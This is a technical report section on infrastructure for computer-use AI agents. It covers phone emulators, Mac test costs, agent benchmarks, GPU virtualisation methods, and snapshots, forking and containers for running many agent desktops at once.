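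Microsoft is also making the machines available in more of its agent-building tools. Agents built in Copilot Studio can already use them, and a simpler set-up for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, arrives in preview early next year. Eido, a software company, told Microsoft that its agents use the machines to test real Windows applications, which is what the voice-memo company has in mind.

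### Emulators, simulators and real phones

An emulator, such as Android's, imitates a phone's hardware and runs the phone's actual operating system. Apple's simulator runs a version of the app built for the Mac, with libraries that behave like those on an iPhone, but it doesn't run a complete copy of iOS.

| | Android emulator | iPhone simulator | Real phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on | Linux, Windows or a Mac | A Mac with Xcode | Its own hardware |
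| Return to a clean state | Restore a saved copy | Erase the simulated phone | Remove the app or reset the phone |
| Good for | Menus, layouts, most functions | Menus, layouts, most functions | Final tests |
| Doesn't show | Faults on a particular maker's phone | Real speed, battery use, phone calls | Faults on other models |

The Android emulator is fast enough for an agent only if it can run instructions directly on the computer's processor, using the same hardware support as a virtual machine. If the agent's computer is itself a virtual machine, the provider has to allow one virtual machine inside another, and some don't. Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* runs its Android machines on a hardware-accelerated emulator, with helper software inside the simulated phone to deliver taps and text.

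For the voice-memo app, an agent can use the simulator to check that the recording button appears in the right place and that the app saves a file, but not to test what happens to a recording when somebody calls the phone. The company therefore needs a real iPhone to test on at least before each release, rented or plugged into an agent's Mac. A real phone takes longer to prepare and an agent can't duplicate it, so it makes sense to find ordinary faults in the simulator first.

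### What three systems cost

The desktop version of the voice-memo program needs a test on Linux, Windows and macOS, each assumed to take 20 minutes. For Windows, the table uses Microsoft's price of $0.40 an hour. For Linux, it uses the $0.05 an hour that Anthropic charges for its command-line sandbox, though a machine with a desktop would cost more. For the Mac, it assumes the same hourly price as Windows, to show how much the 24-hour minimum adds by itself.

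| Machine | One test in a day | 72 tests in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| Windows | $0.40 | $9.60 |
| Mac, 24-hour minimum | $9.60 | $9.60 |
| All three | $10.02 | $20.40 |
| Cost per release tested | $10.02 | $0.28 |

The Mac accounts for 96% of the cost with one test a day, but it costs no more than Windows with 72 tests run back to back, which fills the 24 hours. The customer may also run two macOS guests on a rented Mac, if the provider hasn't already used virtual machines of its own there. A Mac that is powerful enough could then complete 144 tests for the same $9.60.

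These figures exclude the cost of running the model. In the office tests by Artificial Analysis, one attempt through the browser cost $0.17 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $2.90 with Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, one attempt on each of the three systems would add about $0.51 with Terra or $8.70 with Opus. With Terra, an occasional Mac test costs far more in machine time than in tokens.

The company could test every small change on Linux and Windows and save up the Mac tests for one day a week. It could also buy a Mac, since the 24-hour minimum applies only to rentals. Renting one for 100 days at $9.60 a day costs $960, which would pay for much of a small Mac. A Mac can host Linux guests and, with suitable software and a licence, the version of Windows for Arm processors. Under Apple's terms, only a Mac can run all three systems. But some older Windows programs and drivers don't work on the Arm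 version, and testing on it may miss problems that customers have on ordinary PCs.

### How well agents do on a Mac

Fu and colleagues published the most detailed test of agents on macOS, MacAgentBench, in June 2026. It has 676 tasks in 25 applications, including Apple's Pages, Numbers and Keynote. The team wrote or adapted 169 basic tasks and made four variants of each by rewording the instructions and changing details such as names and dates, so the benchmark covers fewer than 676 distinct problems.

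Of the 676 tasks, 404 (59.8%) involve both the screen and the command line, 148 only the command line and 124 only the screen. Programs check the result by reading files, settings and the state of applications. For tasks that involve several applications, they also check an average of 4.1 intermediate goals, such as whether the agent created a calendar before adding events to it.

The team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in three harnesses. Each agent had up to 50 steps per task.

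| Harness | What it gives the model | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 39.2% |
| AgentS3 | Several cooperating agents | 66.9% |
| OpenClaw | Command line, AppleScript and prepared skills | 73.7% |

AppleScript is Apple's language for controlling Mac applications with text commands, so an agent can ask Calendar to add an event without finding the button. Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's advantage mainly to its skills, which are prepared instructions for particular jobs. OpenClaw did much better than the baseline on tasks its skills covered, but worse on the others with most models. Some smaller models couldn't use OpenClaw at all because they failed to write commands in the format it expects.

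The choice of tasks also favours agents with a command line, since only 18% of the tasks rely on the screen alone. A model's rank depended on the harness. With screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 completed 58.4% of the tasks and easily beat Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model in OpenClaw. Both models are now old, so the differences between harnesses are more useful than the absolute scores.

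Fu and colleagues also made a Mac much quicker to reset. They run macOS in QEMU, a free hypervisor, inside a Docker container. All the virtual machines share one disk image, and each stores only its own changes, which take up about 1 GB. A new virtual machine is ready in 30 seconds. An earlier benchmark, macOSWorld, used physical Macs rented from AWS and needed 15 minutes to restore one. At those speeds, resetting a single machine for each of 676 tasks would take 5.6 hours with the virtual machines and 169 hours with the physical Macs.

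Apple's licence also restricts a company that copies this method. The researchers designed the system to run many guests on one server, but Apple's terms for macOS 26 allow only two, and only on a Mac.

### Does skill carry over from one system to another?

An agent that has learned to work on Linux already knows a good deal about using a Mac. Websites look nearly the same on both, programs such as Blender keep most of their menus, and many typed commands work unchanged. The two systems differ in details such as keyboard shortcuts, permission prompts, the location of settings and the commands that control applications. OpenClaw's results suggest that written notes can supply much of this information, so a company may not need a model trained specifically for the Mac.

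Knowledge of a particular operating system also goes out of date. When Fu and colleagues adapted 63 tasks from an older macOS benchmark, they had to rewrite the programs that checked the results because Apple had changed AppleScript commands and rearranged application interfaces. An agent's notes for one version of macOS could fail on the next for the same reason.

Developers now train agents on several operating systems at once. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a pool of Linux, Windows and macOS virtual machines with more than 100 different set-ups. They made new set-ups from existing ones by removing applications at random and rearranging the desktop, which added variety with little extra work. They also took tasks from tutorial videos for a wide range of programs. The model uses the same basic actions on every system and gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in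 each direction, whatever the size of the screen.

The resulting model has only 27 billion parameters but scored 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified, close to the 83.5% of the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 it scored 36.9%, well below the leading models. A model trained on a mixture of systems can evidently do well on Linux, where OSWorld runs. Yu and colleagues' OSWorld scores don't measure how much the Linux practice would help on a Mac.

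*RecreationWorld* tests how well agents copy running applications and covers more systems, with 50 tasks each for Ubuntu (a version of Linux), macOS, Windows, Android and the web. GPT-6 Astra led with 58.1% overall. It was the only one of ten models to produce a copy that passed every programmatic test on more than one platform, so models still rarely work reliably across systems on this demanding kind of task.

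The Alibaba team then trained two models on 35,000 successful attempts, 7,000 from each platform. Both improved on five other benchmarks, which covered programming and office-style computer work, by up to 17.9 points, so practice at copying applications helped with different jobs. But the training included every platform, and the gains could have come from better programming or more careful checking. A direct test of transfer between platforms would leave macOS out of the training and measure whether the model still improved there.

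Without such a test, the voice-memo company shouldn't assume that an agent with a good record on Linux will be equally reliable on its Mac. A simple check is to give the agent an old release with known faults on each system and count how many it finds. If the agent misses a fault only on the Mac, the company can check the saved screenshots to see whether it misunderstood the system or never reached the faulty screen.

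## What does an agent need a GPU for, and how can it get one?

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip with many small arithmetic units that apply the same calculation to many numbers at once. The voice-memo company can test its app on Linux, Windows and macOS without a powerful GPU, because a recording button and a list of memos are easy to draw. But suppose it wants to add a small AI model that removes background noise and a web page that shows each recording as a rotating 3D waveform. An agent that builds these may need a GPU.

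### Drawing, computing and running the agent

An agent may need a GPU to draw its screen, to do calculations for its task, or to run the model that controls it. 3D design programs, games and some web pages send drawing commands to the GPU, which can also compress and decompress video. Calculations for a task include training the noise-removal model and simulating the airflow around a car. The model that controls the agent normally runs in its developer's data centre, so the agent's own machine needs no GPU for it unless the owner runs the model locally, as on AMD's boxes.

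These jobs need very different amounts of memory. Twenty full-screen windows of 1920 × 1080 pixels take up only 166 MB at the four bytes per pixel that GPUs usually store. Training a model by a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, before counting the data that passes through it. A noise-removal model with 100 million parameters would need at least 1.6 GB to train, and one with a billion parameters would need at least 16 GB. A trained model with 200 billion parameters needs about 100 GB to run, even when compressed to half a byte per parameter.

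The jobs also use different software. Programs draw graphics through interfaces such as OpenGL, Vulkan and Apple's Metal, while most AI training uses NVIDIA's CUDA, so a sandbox can support CUDA without supporting 3D graphics, or the reverse.

### Drawing without a GPU

On a machine without a GPU, a software renderer can draw 3D scenes on the CPU. Many virtual machines depend on one. QEMU's *VirtIO GPU* explains that the hypervisor's default Virtio graphics device handles only 2D graphics, so the guest has to draw everything else in software. TenBox, which gives each agent a Linux desktop, also has a Virtio graphics device, but its feature list doesn't mention 3D acceleration.

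Software rendering can be extremely slow. Frank (2025), in *add virtio-vga-gl Vulkan (venus) support*, timed the racing game SuperTuxKart at 1024 × 768 pixels on a computer with a GPU built into its AMD processor. The virtual machine had four processor cores. In two of the runs, it forwarded the game's drawing commands to the host's GPU.

| Where the drawing happens | Interface | Typical frames per second |
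|---|---|---|
| Host's GPU, no virtual machine | Vulkan | 194 |
| Host's GPU, commands forwarded by Venus | Vulkan | 86 |
| Host's GPU, commands forwarded by VirGL | OpenGL | 77 |
| Virtual machine's processor | OpenGL | 9–10 |
| Virtual machine's processor | Vulkan | 2 |

Most people would find the game unplayable at 10 frames a second, but an agent that gets a screenshot every three or four seconds loses much less, because each screenshot still shows a complete picture. Slow drawing is a problem when the agent must test an animation or react to a game, and it uses processor cores that the agent may need to build the app.

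Helix, which sells GPU-accelerated desktops, argues in *Virtual Desktops for AI Agents* that software rendering makes a desktop worse for both the agent and the people watching it. The argument is convincing for people watching a live stream, but a model that works from screenshots gets nearly the same image with or without a GPU.

Some programs draw nothing without a GPU. Web pages show 3D graphics through an interface called WebGL, and Chrome used to switch automatically to SwiftShader, a software renderer, when it had no usable GPU. *Intent to Remove* (Adrian, 2025) announced the end of this fallback, which handled about 2.7% of WebGL use. The fallback is a security risk because SwiftShader generates machine code inside a process that all open websites share, so an attacker might need only one bug to get from one site to another.

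In the same discussion, Chrome engineer Geoff Lang wrote that the change had reached all users of Chrome 141 and later by about 19 November 2025. On Windows, Chrome now uses WARP, Microsoft's software renderer, instead. On Linux, Chrome has no default replacement, although Lang hoped to support the renderers that many Linux systems already include.

The voice-memo company's waveform page may therefore show an error on an agent's Linux machine while working normally for customers. An agent that doesn't know its machine lacks a GPU could report a fault in the page and spend hours trying to fix it. A Chrome start-up option turns SwiftShader back on, but Google intends it for testing and warns against using it with untrusted content. The agent can use it to test the company's own page, then browse other websites in a normal Chrome session without that option.

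Website developers can also make their pages easier to draw. The mapping company Esri told the Chrome team that many of its public-sector customers work on virtual machines without a GPU. When Esri's software detects that there is no GPU, it draws only some of the frames and reuses the last one in between by stretching or moving it.

### Giving one machine the whole card

The simplest way to give a virtual machine a GPU is passthrough, as with a USB device. The guest then controls the card with the card maker's ordinary driver. On Linux this takes four steps:

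1. The owner turns on the IOMMU, a part of the computer that limits which memory a device can reach.
2. The host's graphics driver releases the card.
3. A Linux framework called VFIO takes over the card and makes it available to the hypervisor.
4. The hypervisor connects the card to the guest, which loads its own driver.

A GPU reads and writes memory without going through the processor, so without an IOMMU to restrict it, the card could reach any part of the host's memory. The programmer ShadowCurse (2026), who wrote passthrough code for the microVM software Firecracker, therefore calls the IOMMU mandatory. If the hardware can't separate two devices from each other, both must go to the same virtual machine.

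Passthrough is the most direct way to run CUDA in a virtual machine, and the GPU runs nearly as fast as it would on a physical machine. But only one virtual machine can use each card at a time, even if its agent spends most of its time waiting for the model to respond.

Releasing the card can also be difficult, because NVIDIA's host driver is "notoriously sticky", according to CloudRift's *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV*. A company might want to keep some cards on the host to run the agent's model and give others to the agents' virtual machines. CloudRift says this works only with NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver. In February 2026, NVIDIA told CloudRift that NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its commercial package, doesn't support this arrangement.

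### Dividing a card and taking turns

Some cards can be split in hardware. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), splits certain data-centre cards into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and arithmetic units. A heavy job in one part hardly slows the others, but it can't use their arithmetic units even when they are idle.

The hypervisor also has to attach each part of the GPU to its virtual machine. One common method is SR-IOV, which Virtuozzo's *Attaching host devices to virtual machines* describes for network adapters. One physical adapter appears to the host as several, and the hypervisor can attach each one to a different virtual machine. Some GPUs also support SR-IOV.

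With time-sharing, the virtual machines take turns using the whole set of arithmetic units. NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) system normally works this way, and gives each virtual machine a fixed share of the card's memory. Suppose drawing one frame takes 5 ms. If three desktops are drawing at once, a full round takes 15 ms and each gets about 67 frames a second. With twelve, a round takes 60 ms and each gets about 17. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, so all twelve would rarely be drawing at once.

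The drivers are harder to manage than with passthrough because the host and guest need compatible versions. NVIDIA also charges for vGPU licences. It lists faults that can follow moving a running virtual machine to another server, including memory errors that may make CUDA programs fail in versions 20.0 to 20.2. For an overnight training job, it is safer to keep the virtual machine on the same server.

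Finding out which cards can do any of this takes some work. *GPU Support*, from the community reference Open-IOV, says that missing technical documentation has slowed the adoption of GPU virtualisation.

### Forwarding the drawing commands

A paravirtual graphics device keeps the GPU under the host's control and lets the host and all its guests use it at the same time. A driver in the guest sends each program's drawing commands to the host, which runs them on the real GPU. On Linux, a library called virglrenderer usually does this. *The state of GFX virtualization using virglrenderer* (Noël, Osipenko and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways the library can work.

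VirGL forwards OpenGL commands but does much of the work twice. Programs send a GPU small pieces of code, called shaders, that calculate the position and colour of what it draws. With VirGL, the guest compiles a shader into an intermediate form, then the host translates that form and compiles it again. A single host thread handles commands from all of a guest's OpenGL programs, so two programs running together slow each other down considerably. Its advantage is that it works on older hosts without Vulkan.

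Venus forwards Vulkan commands with few changes and passes shaders on unchanged. It runs in a separate process on the host, so a graphics driver failure doesn't crash the virtual machine. OpenGL programs can use it through Zink, a driver that translates OpenGL into Vulkan.

A native context works at a lower level. The guest runs a driver made for the host's card, and the host passes that driver's requests to its own kernel. Noël and colleagues expect this to be the fastest of the three and say most programs can run as fast as on a physical machine, although allocating graphics memory takes longer. But each type of card needs its own version. QEMU now lists versions for AMD and Intel GPUs and a few others, but none for NVIDIA.

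NVIDIA's cards can use Venus instead. Noël and colleagues reported problems with this in January 2025, but Mesa's *Virtio-GPU Venus* now lists NVIDIA driver 570.86 and later as compatible. A host with an Intel processor also needs Linux 6.16, QEMU 11 and a special setting. The guest drivers for all three methods are part of Mesa, the standard collection of open-source graphics drivers for Linux. These drivers don't let a guest run ordinary CUDA programs, so an agent that trains models with CUDA needs passthrough or part of a divided card.

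Noël and colleagues report that programs using Venus often run almost as fast as on the host, but in Frank's test Venus reached only 44% of the host's frame rate. Both findings may be right if Venus adds about the same delay to every frame. In Frank's test, a frame took about 5 ms on the host and 12 ms through Venus, about 7 ms more. With the same delay, a complicated scene that takes 50 ms on the host would take 57 ms through Venus, and the frame rate would drop from 20 frames a second to about 17.5. The delay may come from the host and guest waiting for each other, which Noël and colleagues name as the main limit on speed. Frank tested only one game, so this explanation is still a guess.

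### How many desktops fit on a card?

The following illustrative calculation assumes a card with 48 GB of memory, used only for drawing, and hardware that can divide it into at most four parts.

With hardware division, each of the four desktops gets 12 GB of the card's 48 GB. With time-sharing and a fixed 4 GB for each desktop, the card holds 48 / 4 = 12 desktops. Forwarding has no fixed shares, so if desktops use 2 GB on average and the owner keeps 4 GB free, the card holds (48 − 4) / 2 = 22 desktops.

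The last figure is the least reliable. If one of the 22 agents opens a 3D project that needs 6 GB, the card is full, because 21 × 2 + 6 = 48. If another agent then opens one, its program may crash. A fixed 4 GB share would be too small for the project, but the failure would affect only the desktop that opened it.

| Method | Separation between desktops | Speed | Drivers | Desktops on this card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
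| Passthrough | Strong, enforced by the IOMMU | Close to a physical machine | Ordinary driver in the guest | 1 |
| Hardware division | Strong, with separate memory and arithmetic units | A fixed part of the card | Only certain cards | 4 |
| Time-sharing | Separate memory, shared arithmetic units | Depends on the other desktops | Compatible versions on host and guest | 12 |
| Forwarding | Depends on the host's graphics software | 40–44% of the host's in Frank's test | Mesa in a Linux guest | 22 |

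Helix says it runs more than 15 isolated 4K desktops on one server and that giving each desktop its own GPU "doesn't scale to a fleet". It doesn't say how many GPUs that server has. Each GPU could be running more than 15 desktops if the server has only one, or about two if it has eight, like Helix's largest ready-made machine. A 4K picture takes up only 33 MB, so the limit would depend on the programs the desktops run, not the resolution.

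### GPUs in microVMs and containers

MicroVMs often can't use a GPU because their designers left out PCI, the standard link between a computer's processor and expansion cards such as GPUs. QEMU's own microVM type has no PCI, and Depot's *The differences between QEMU microvm and Cloud Hypervisor* points out that this rules out direct GPU passthrough. Cloud Hypervisor, another program for small virtual machines, supports passthrough and now uses Linux's newer interface for it.

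Firecracker has had optional PCI support since version 1.13, but ShadowCurse's proposal to add passthrough was still open in June 2026. Version 1.16, released that month, previewed a way to add virtual disks, memory and network adapters to a running microVM, but not GPUs.

Under ShadowCurse's proposal, Firecracker can't take a snapshot of a microVM that has a GPU, because it can't read the GPU's internal state. A service that starts agents quickly by restoring a saved microVM would have to boot each GPU machine from scratch. The guest also can't divide its GPU any further.

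Even with passthrough, a microVM's small Linux system may lack the GPU driver. Kata Containers, for example, runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine. Its default guest kernel has no GPU support, so users have to build a kernel that has it, according to Kata's *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*. Kata's *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes an NVIDIA tool that prepares the cards automatically on larger clusters.

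Docker's sandboxes have the same difficulty. *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental feature for NVIDIA cards on Linux computers with Intel-type processors. Nothing else may be using the card, so a PC whose only GPU runs its monitor won't work. The user also has to build a driver package that matches the sandbox's kernel, and rebuild it after each upgrade of Docker's software.

NVIDIA avoids some of this by switching hypervisors. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, its agent sandbox OpenShell normally starts microVMs with a small hypervisor called libkrun, but on Linux it uses QEMU for microVMs that need a GPU. Each microVM can have at most one GPU.

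An ordinary container doesn't need passthrough, because it shares the host's kernel and can use the GPU driver there. This is fast, but it exposes a large and complicated driver to the agent's programs. gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a substitute kernel between the container and its host. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it checks each request to the NVIDIA driver against a list and forwards only the permitted ones. The document says the effect on GPU-heavy work is negligible but gives no measurements.

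The list has to match the driver version exactly, because NVIDIA can change the format of these requests with any release. gVisor allows computation by default, but the operator has to turn on graphics and video separately. It doesn't support the device files used to manage MIG. It also protects much less against faults in the NVIDIA driver itself than against other Linux faults.

Services that rent out sandboxes have the same limits. Northflank's comparison table lists E2B, Fly.io's Sprites and Vercel Sandbox as having no GPUs, and all three run on Firecracker. Modal offers GPUs with gVisor. Northflank also lists its own sandboxes, Hugging Face's and OpenShell as having direct GPU access. Northflank competes with most of these companies, but its table is consistent with what Firecracker and gVisor can do.

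An agent in a sandbox without a GPU can still use one on another machine. It can write the training program for the noise-removal model, send it to a GPU server and download the trained model. This works for most calculations, but not for a 3D program that has to draw on the agent's own screen.

### GPUs on a Mac

On Macs with Apple processors, the GPU is built into the processor, so there is no separate card to pass through. Instead, a macOS guest gets a virtual graphics device and uses the host's GPU through Metal.

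Apple said in its session on macOS 27 that macOS guests can use two of Metal's more advanced features. Argument buffers let a program hand over a group of images and other data at once, rather than one item at a time. Indirect command buffers let a program prepare drawing commands in advance and reuse them. Both reduce the work of issuing commands, which may help particularly in a virtual machine, but Apple gave no frame rates. An agent can therefore test software that depends on these features in a macOS guest, but it should measure speed on a physical Mac.

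Apple suggests giving Linux guests access to machine-learning accelerators through custom Virtio devices, which could also simulate an unusual instrument. When a program in the guest needs a calculation, the developer's driver puts the data in a queue and notifies the Mac app that runs the virtual machine. The app can run the calculation on the Mac's accelerator, put the result back in the queue and alert the driver with an interrupt.

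This could let an agent on Linux clean up thousands of recordings with the company's noise-removal model while the model itself runs on the Mac. But Apple provides only a way to build such a device. The device doesn't give the guest a standard GPU, and CUDA programs won't work with it. Unless the network delay matters, it is easier to run the model as a small server on the Mac and have the agent send it recordings over the virtual network.

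### Research agents with a GPU budget

Testers can measure how well agents use GPUs for research by giving them a fixed number of cards and hours. The evaluation organisation METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, which compared agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks, such as making a GPU program faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the best agents. The agents tried out ideas much faster than the experts but gained less from extra time.

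A GPU doesn't always improve an agent's results. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, agents entered 75 past machine learning competitions. OpenAI ran an agent based on GPT-4o with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, and it won medals in about the same share of competitions each time. Simple methods could probably do well in many of the competitions, and the agent may not have known how to use the extra hardware. Both tests used models that are now two years old, so current agents may use the same budget much better.

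How the agent uses its GPU time also affects what it learns. Suppose the voice-memo company allows ten GPU-hours for the noise-removal model, and a full training run takes four. An agent that starts with full runs can try only two versions. If it first runs ten-minute trials on a small sample of the recordings, it can compare 24 versions in four hours, fully train the best one in another four and keep two hours for correcting a mistake. However, the version that does best on the sample may not do best on all the recordings.

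## What does it take to run full computers for many agents?

The voice-memo company can manage with a handful of machines, but a company that trains agents needs hundreds or thousands at once. In reinforcement learning, a model tries the same tasks repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. Each attempt needs a computer to itself so that other attempts don't interfere with it.

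### Why a desktop costs more than a code sandbox

A code sandbox may run only a shell and a Python program, but a desktop also runs a display server, a window manager and usually a browser. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) counted about 40 processes in one OSWorld desktop with Chrome, and these occupy memory even while the agent waits for its model to respond. At 4 GB each, 256 desktops need 1 TB of memory, while 256 lightweight Docker containers need 2.6 GB in total.

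A desktop also uses more disk space and starts more slowly. The OSWorld virtual machine occupies 31 GB and takes about half a minute to start.

The state of a desktop is also harder to save or reset than that of a simple code sandbox, where most of what matters is in files. A desktop also has open windows, a clipboard, unsaved documents and websites where the agent is logged in. If one attempt at a task leaves a dialog box open, the next attempt has to deal with it.

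### Saving a machine in mid-task

A snapshot lets an agent start from a prepared machine instead of booting a new one. To take a full snapshot, the hypervisor pauses the virtual machine, saves its memory, processor state and device state, preserves the disk as it was at that moment, and then resumes the machine. When the hypervisor restores the snapshot, every program continues from where it was. The voice-memo company could save a machine with the app open on its recording screen and begin each test there.

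Rolling a computer back to an earlier state requires restoring its memory and files from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on the disk, while a program restored without its files may read files that have changed since its memory was saved.

Their comparison covers common ways to save and restore a sandbox. They measured the times for E2B and DeltaBox on programming tasks.

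| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Keeps programs running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker image, then restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | No |
| Firecracker snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Yes, but the disk needs its own snapshot |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes |

A one-second delay matters little if a machine resets once per task, but it adds up when an agent saves its state after nearly every action so that it can go back and try something else. In such searches, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with the slower methods and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

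DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. An average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the model's next answer. Its fastest restore method suits single-threaded programs, but a desktop has dozens of processes, many with several threads.

### Sharing one disk among many machines

Copy-on-write saves disk space in the same way, for example when several macOS guests share one disk file. Each machine reads any block of data it has never changed from the shared base image. The first time it changes a block, the system writes the new version to that machine's own layer of changes and uses that version from then on.

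Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OSGym*, used this method for 128 virtual machines with disks of 24 GB each. Full copies would have taken up 3.1 TB, but the shared base and all the layers together took up 366 GB. That leaves an average of about 2.7 GB for each machine's own data:

(366 − 24) / 128 ≈ 2.7 GB

Preparing a disk took 0.8 seconds instead of 30. The disk space saved shrinks as the machines write more, and the physical disk can run out of space while every machine still appears to have plenty.

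Systems also differ in how much they copy when a program changes a file. Some copy the whole file the first time any part of it changes, while others copy only the small blocks affected. If an agent corrects one title in a 2 GB video project, the first kind copies 2 GB and the second may copy only a few kilobytes.

### Forking a running machine

Forking turns one running machine into several that start out identical and then run independently. It uses copy-on-write for memory, which computers divide into pages, often of 4 KiB. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a system from NVIDIA. When a machine forks, the system marks every page as read-only. All the forks read the same pages until one of them tries to write to one. The processor then interrupts the program, the system gives that fork a private copy of the page, and the program resumes normally.

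This suits programs that load a lot of data and change little of it. In a chip-design program, TimeTravelContainer cut the time to clone a session from 86.5 to 1.03 seconds. It builds on gVisor, the substitute kernel that some sandboxes use, so it needs no administrator rights or changes to the host's kernel. It can also fork containers that use a GPU, whereas the proposed GPU support for Firecracker rules out snapshots.

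Forking a whole desktop takes more than copying memory. BunshinRL does it in five steps:

1. It briefly freezes every program in the container.
2. It records how the processes relate to each other and which files and connections they have open.
3. It rebuilds the same processes in a new container and points them to the original's memory.
4. It gives the new container a private layer for file changes.
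5. It lets the original continue, and the copy starts to run separately.

The display server runs inside the container, so each fork gets its own windows, pointer and clipboard. Connections between programs inside the container stay open after a fork. BunshinRL closes connections to outside servers, and each fork has to reconnect, because a server can't treat several machines as the same client.

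Huang and colleagues forked one OSWorld desktop 16 times. Together, the original and its forks used 10.0 GB of memory, compared with 17.8 GB when each fork had a private copy and 12.3 GB with microVMs that shared memory. Each fork still added about 0.5 GB, partly because it needs its own picture of the screen.

Forks let many training attempts start from the same point. An attempt that would repeat the first actions of an earlier one can skip them by starting from a fork saved after those actions. BunshinRL combined this with guessing the model's next action and running it in advance on a spare fork. Together, the two techniques shortened a round of training attempts from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes.

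Forks and snapshots cannot undo anything outside the machine. If an agent emails a customer and the system then restores an earlier state, the customer still has the email. If four forks each submit the same order to a real shop, the shop receives four orders. Forks are therefore safest when the agent works with copies of websites or has no access to outside networks.

Waiting forks also use resources. TimeTravelContainer can pause a fork, which frees the processor but leaves the fork's memory occupied, or move its private memory pages to disk. When the fork resumes, it starts at once and loads pages as it needs them.

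### Over a thousand desktops with OSGym

OSGym runs 1,024 desktops at once, each a Linux virtual machine inside a Docker container. Qin and colleagues used them to collect 2,863 trajectories (recorded attempts at a task) in 121 seconds, about 1,420 a minute. Running the attempts one at a time would have taken 32 hours. The attempts were short, at around 15 steps each, and the 121 seconds exclude setting up the machines.

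The cost depended heavily on the choice of server:

| Server | Desktops per server | Cost per desktop per day |
|---|---|---|
| 96 cores, 192 GB of memory | 36 | $2.10 |
| 96 cores, 768 GB of memory | 128 | $0.78 |
| 88 cores, 768 GB of memory, older processor | 128 | $0.23 |

Desktops rarely need the processor at the same moment, so a large group can share it. A small server running one desktop needs enough processor power for that desktop's busiest second. When a server runs many desktops, memory becomes the limit, and it is cheaper to add.

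Renting machines for the whole collection cost $43. At the lowest price in the table, running 1,024 desktops for 121 seconds costs about $0.33, so most of the bill was probably for setup or more expensive servers. It makes sense to budget for hours of rental for a similar run, even if the agents work for only two minutes.

At this scale, something is always failing. OSGym gives every desktop its own manager program, which detects a crash and repairs that desktop without stopping the others. OSGym keeps 128 machines ready on each server, retries a failed action up to ten times by default, and moves the task to another machine if the first fails permanently. It won't create a new desktop when less than 10% of the server's memory is free.

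### The memory for 1,000 desktops

A container can provide a similar Linux desktop with much less memory than a virtual machine. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt OSWorld's desktop as a container. OSWorld's virtual machine comes as a finished disk image without build instructions, so they worked out which applications and settings it contained and wrote a recipe for an equivalent container. They measured both versions with 4 GB of memory and four cores available. The last two columns multiply their results by 1,000.

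| | One virtual machine | One container | 1,000 virtual machines | 1,000 containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in use when idle | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB | 3.8 TB | 0.6 TB |
| Disk space without sharing | 31 GB | 6.8 GB | 31 TB | 6.8 TB |
| Processor use when idle | 5.7% of a core | 1.4% of a core | 57 cores | 14 cores |
| Time to start | 29.3 s | 21.3 s | | |

On servers with 768 GB of memory, OSGym's rule of keeping 10% free leaves 691 GB. The virtual machines would need six servers (3,800 / 691 ≈ 5.5) and the containers only one. At OSGym's lowest price of about $29 a day per server, the virtual machines would cost roughly $177 a day and the containers $29.

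One server wouldn't be enough for 1,000 working agents, though. Desktops use more memory once agents open programs, and Huang and colleagues found that each ordinary container copy of a desktop added about 1 GB. The processor would also limit the number of agents. OSGym runs 128 desktops on 88 cores, while running 1,000 on the same server would put about 11 on each core. Containers still save money, but less than the memory figures suggest.

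The container version also behaves slightly differently. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 models on 332 tasks in both versions. The scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the models ranked in almost the same order. But the nine best models all scored lower in the container, with GPT-5.5 falling from 72.3% to 67.9%. The difference hardly matters for training, but scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

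### What a container gives up

The saving comes from sharing the host's kernel, which gives weaker isolation than virtual machines. A developer training its own model on prepared tasks may accept this more readily than a cloud company with unrelated customers.

A Linux container can't supply Windows or macOS. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) tested its model on a large collection of applications, but left out 22 Windows environments that needed virtual machine images and seven Android ones. Even where a container is technically enough, somebody has to make the software work in it. The paper left out another 71 environments whose Linux set-up was incomplete or had failed, often because a program didn't start in time.

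Virtual machines can be slower as well as larger. In Huang and colleagues' tests with OSWorld, a system based on microVMs took 1.2 times as long as BunshinRL to finish the same recorded attempts. The host first assigns a processor core to a virtual machine, and then the guest's kernel assigns it to a program. The delays from this extra layer of scheduling accumulate when one server runs dozens of busy desktops.

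### Sharing the programs themselves

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets several environments share the same running programs. For example, two agents shopping on a test website use one web server, but each has its own shopping cart, login session and branch of the database. The system attaches an identity to every action so that the server reads and changes the right agent's data. Anything the agents can't safely share stays private.

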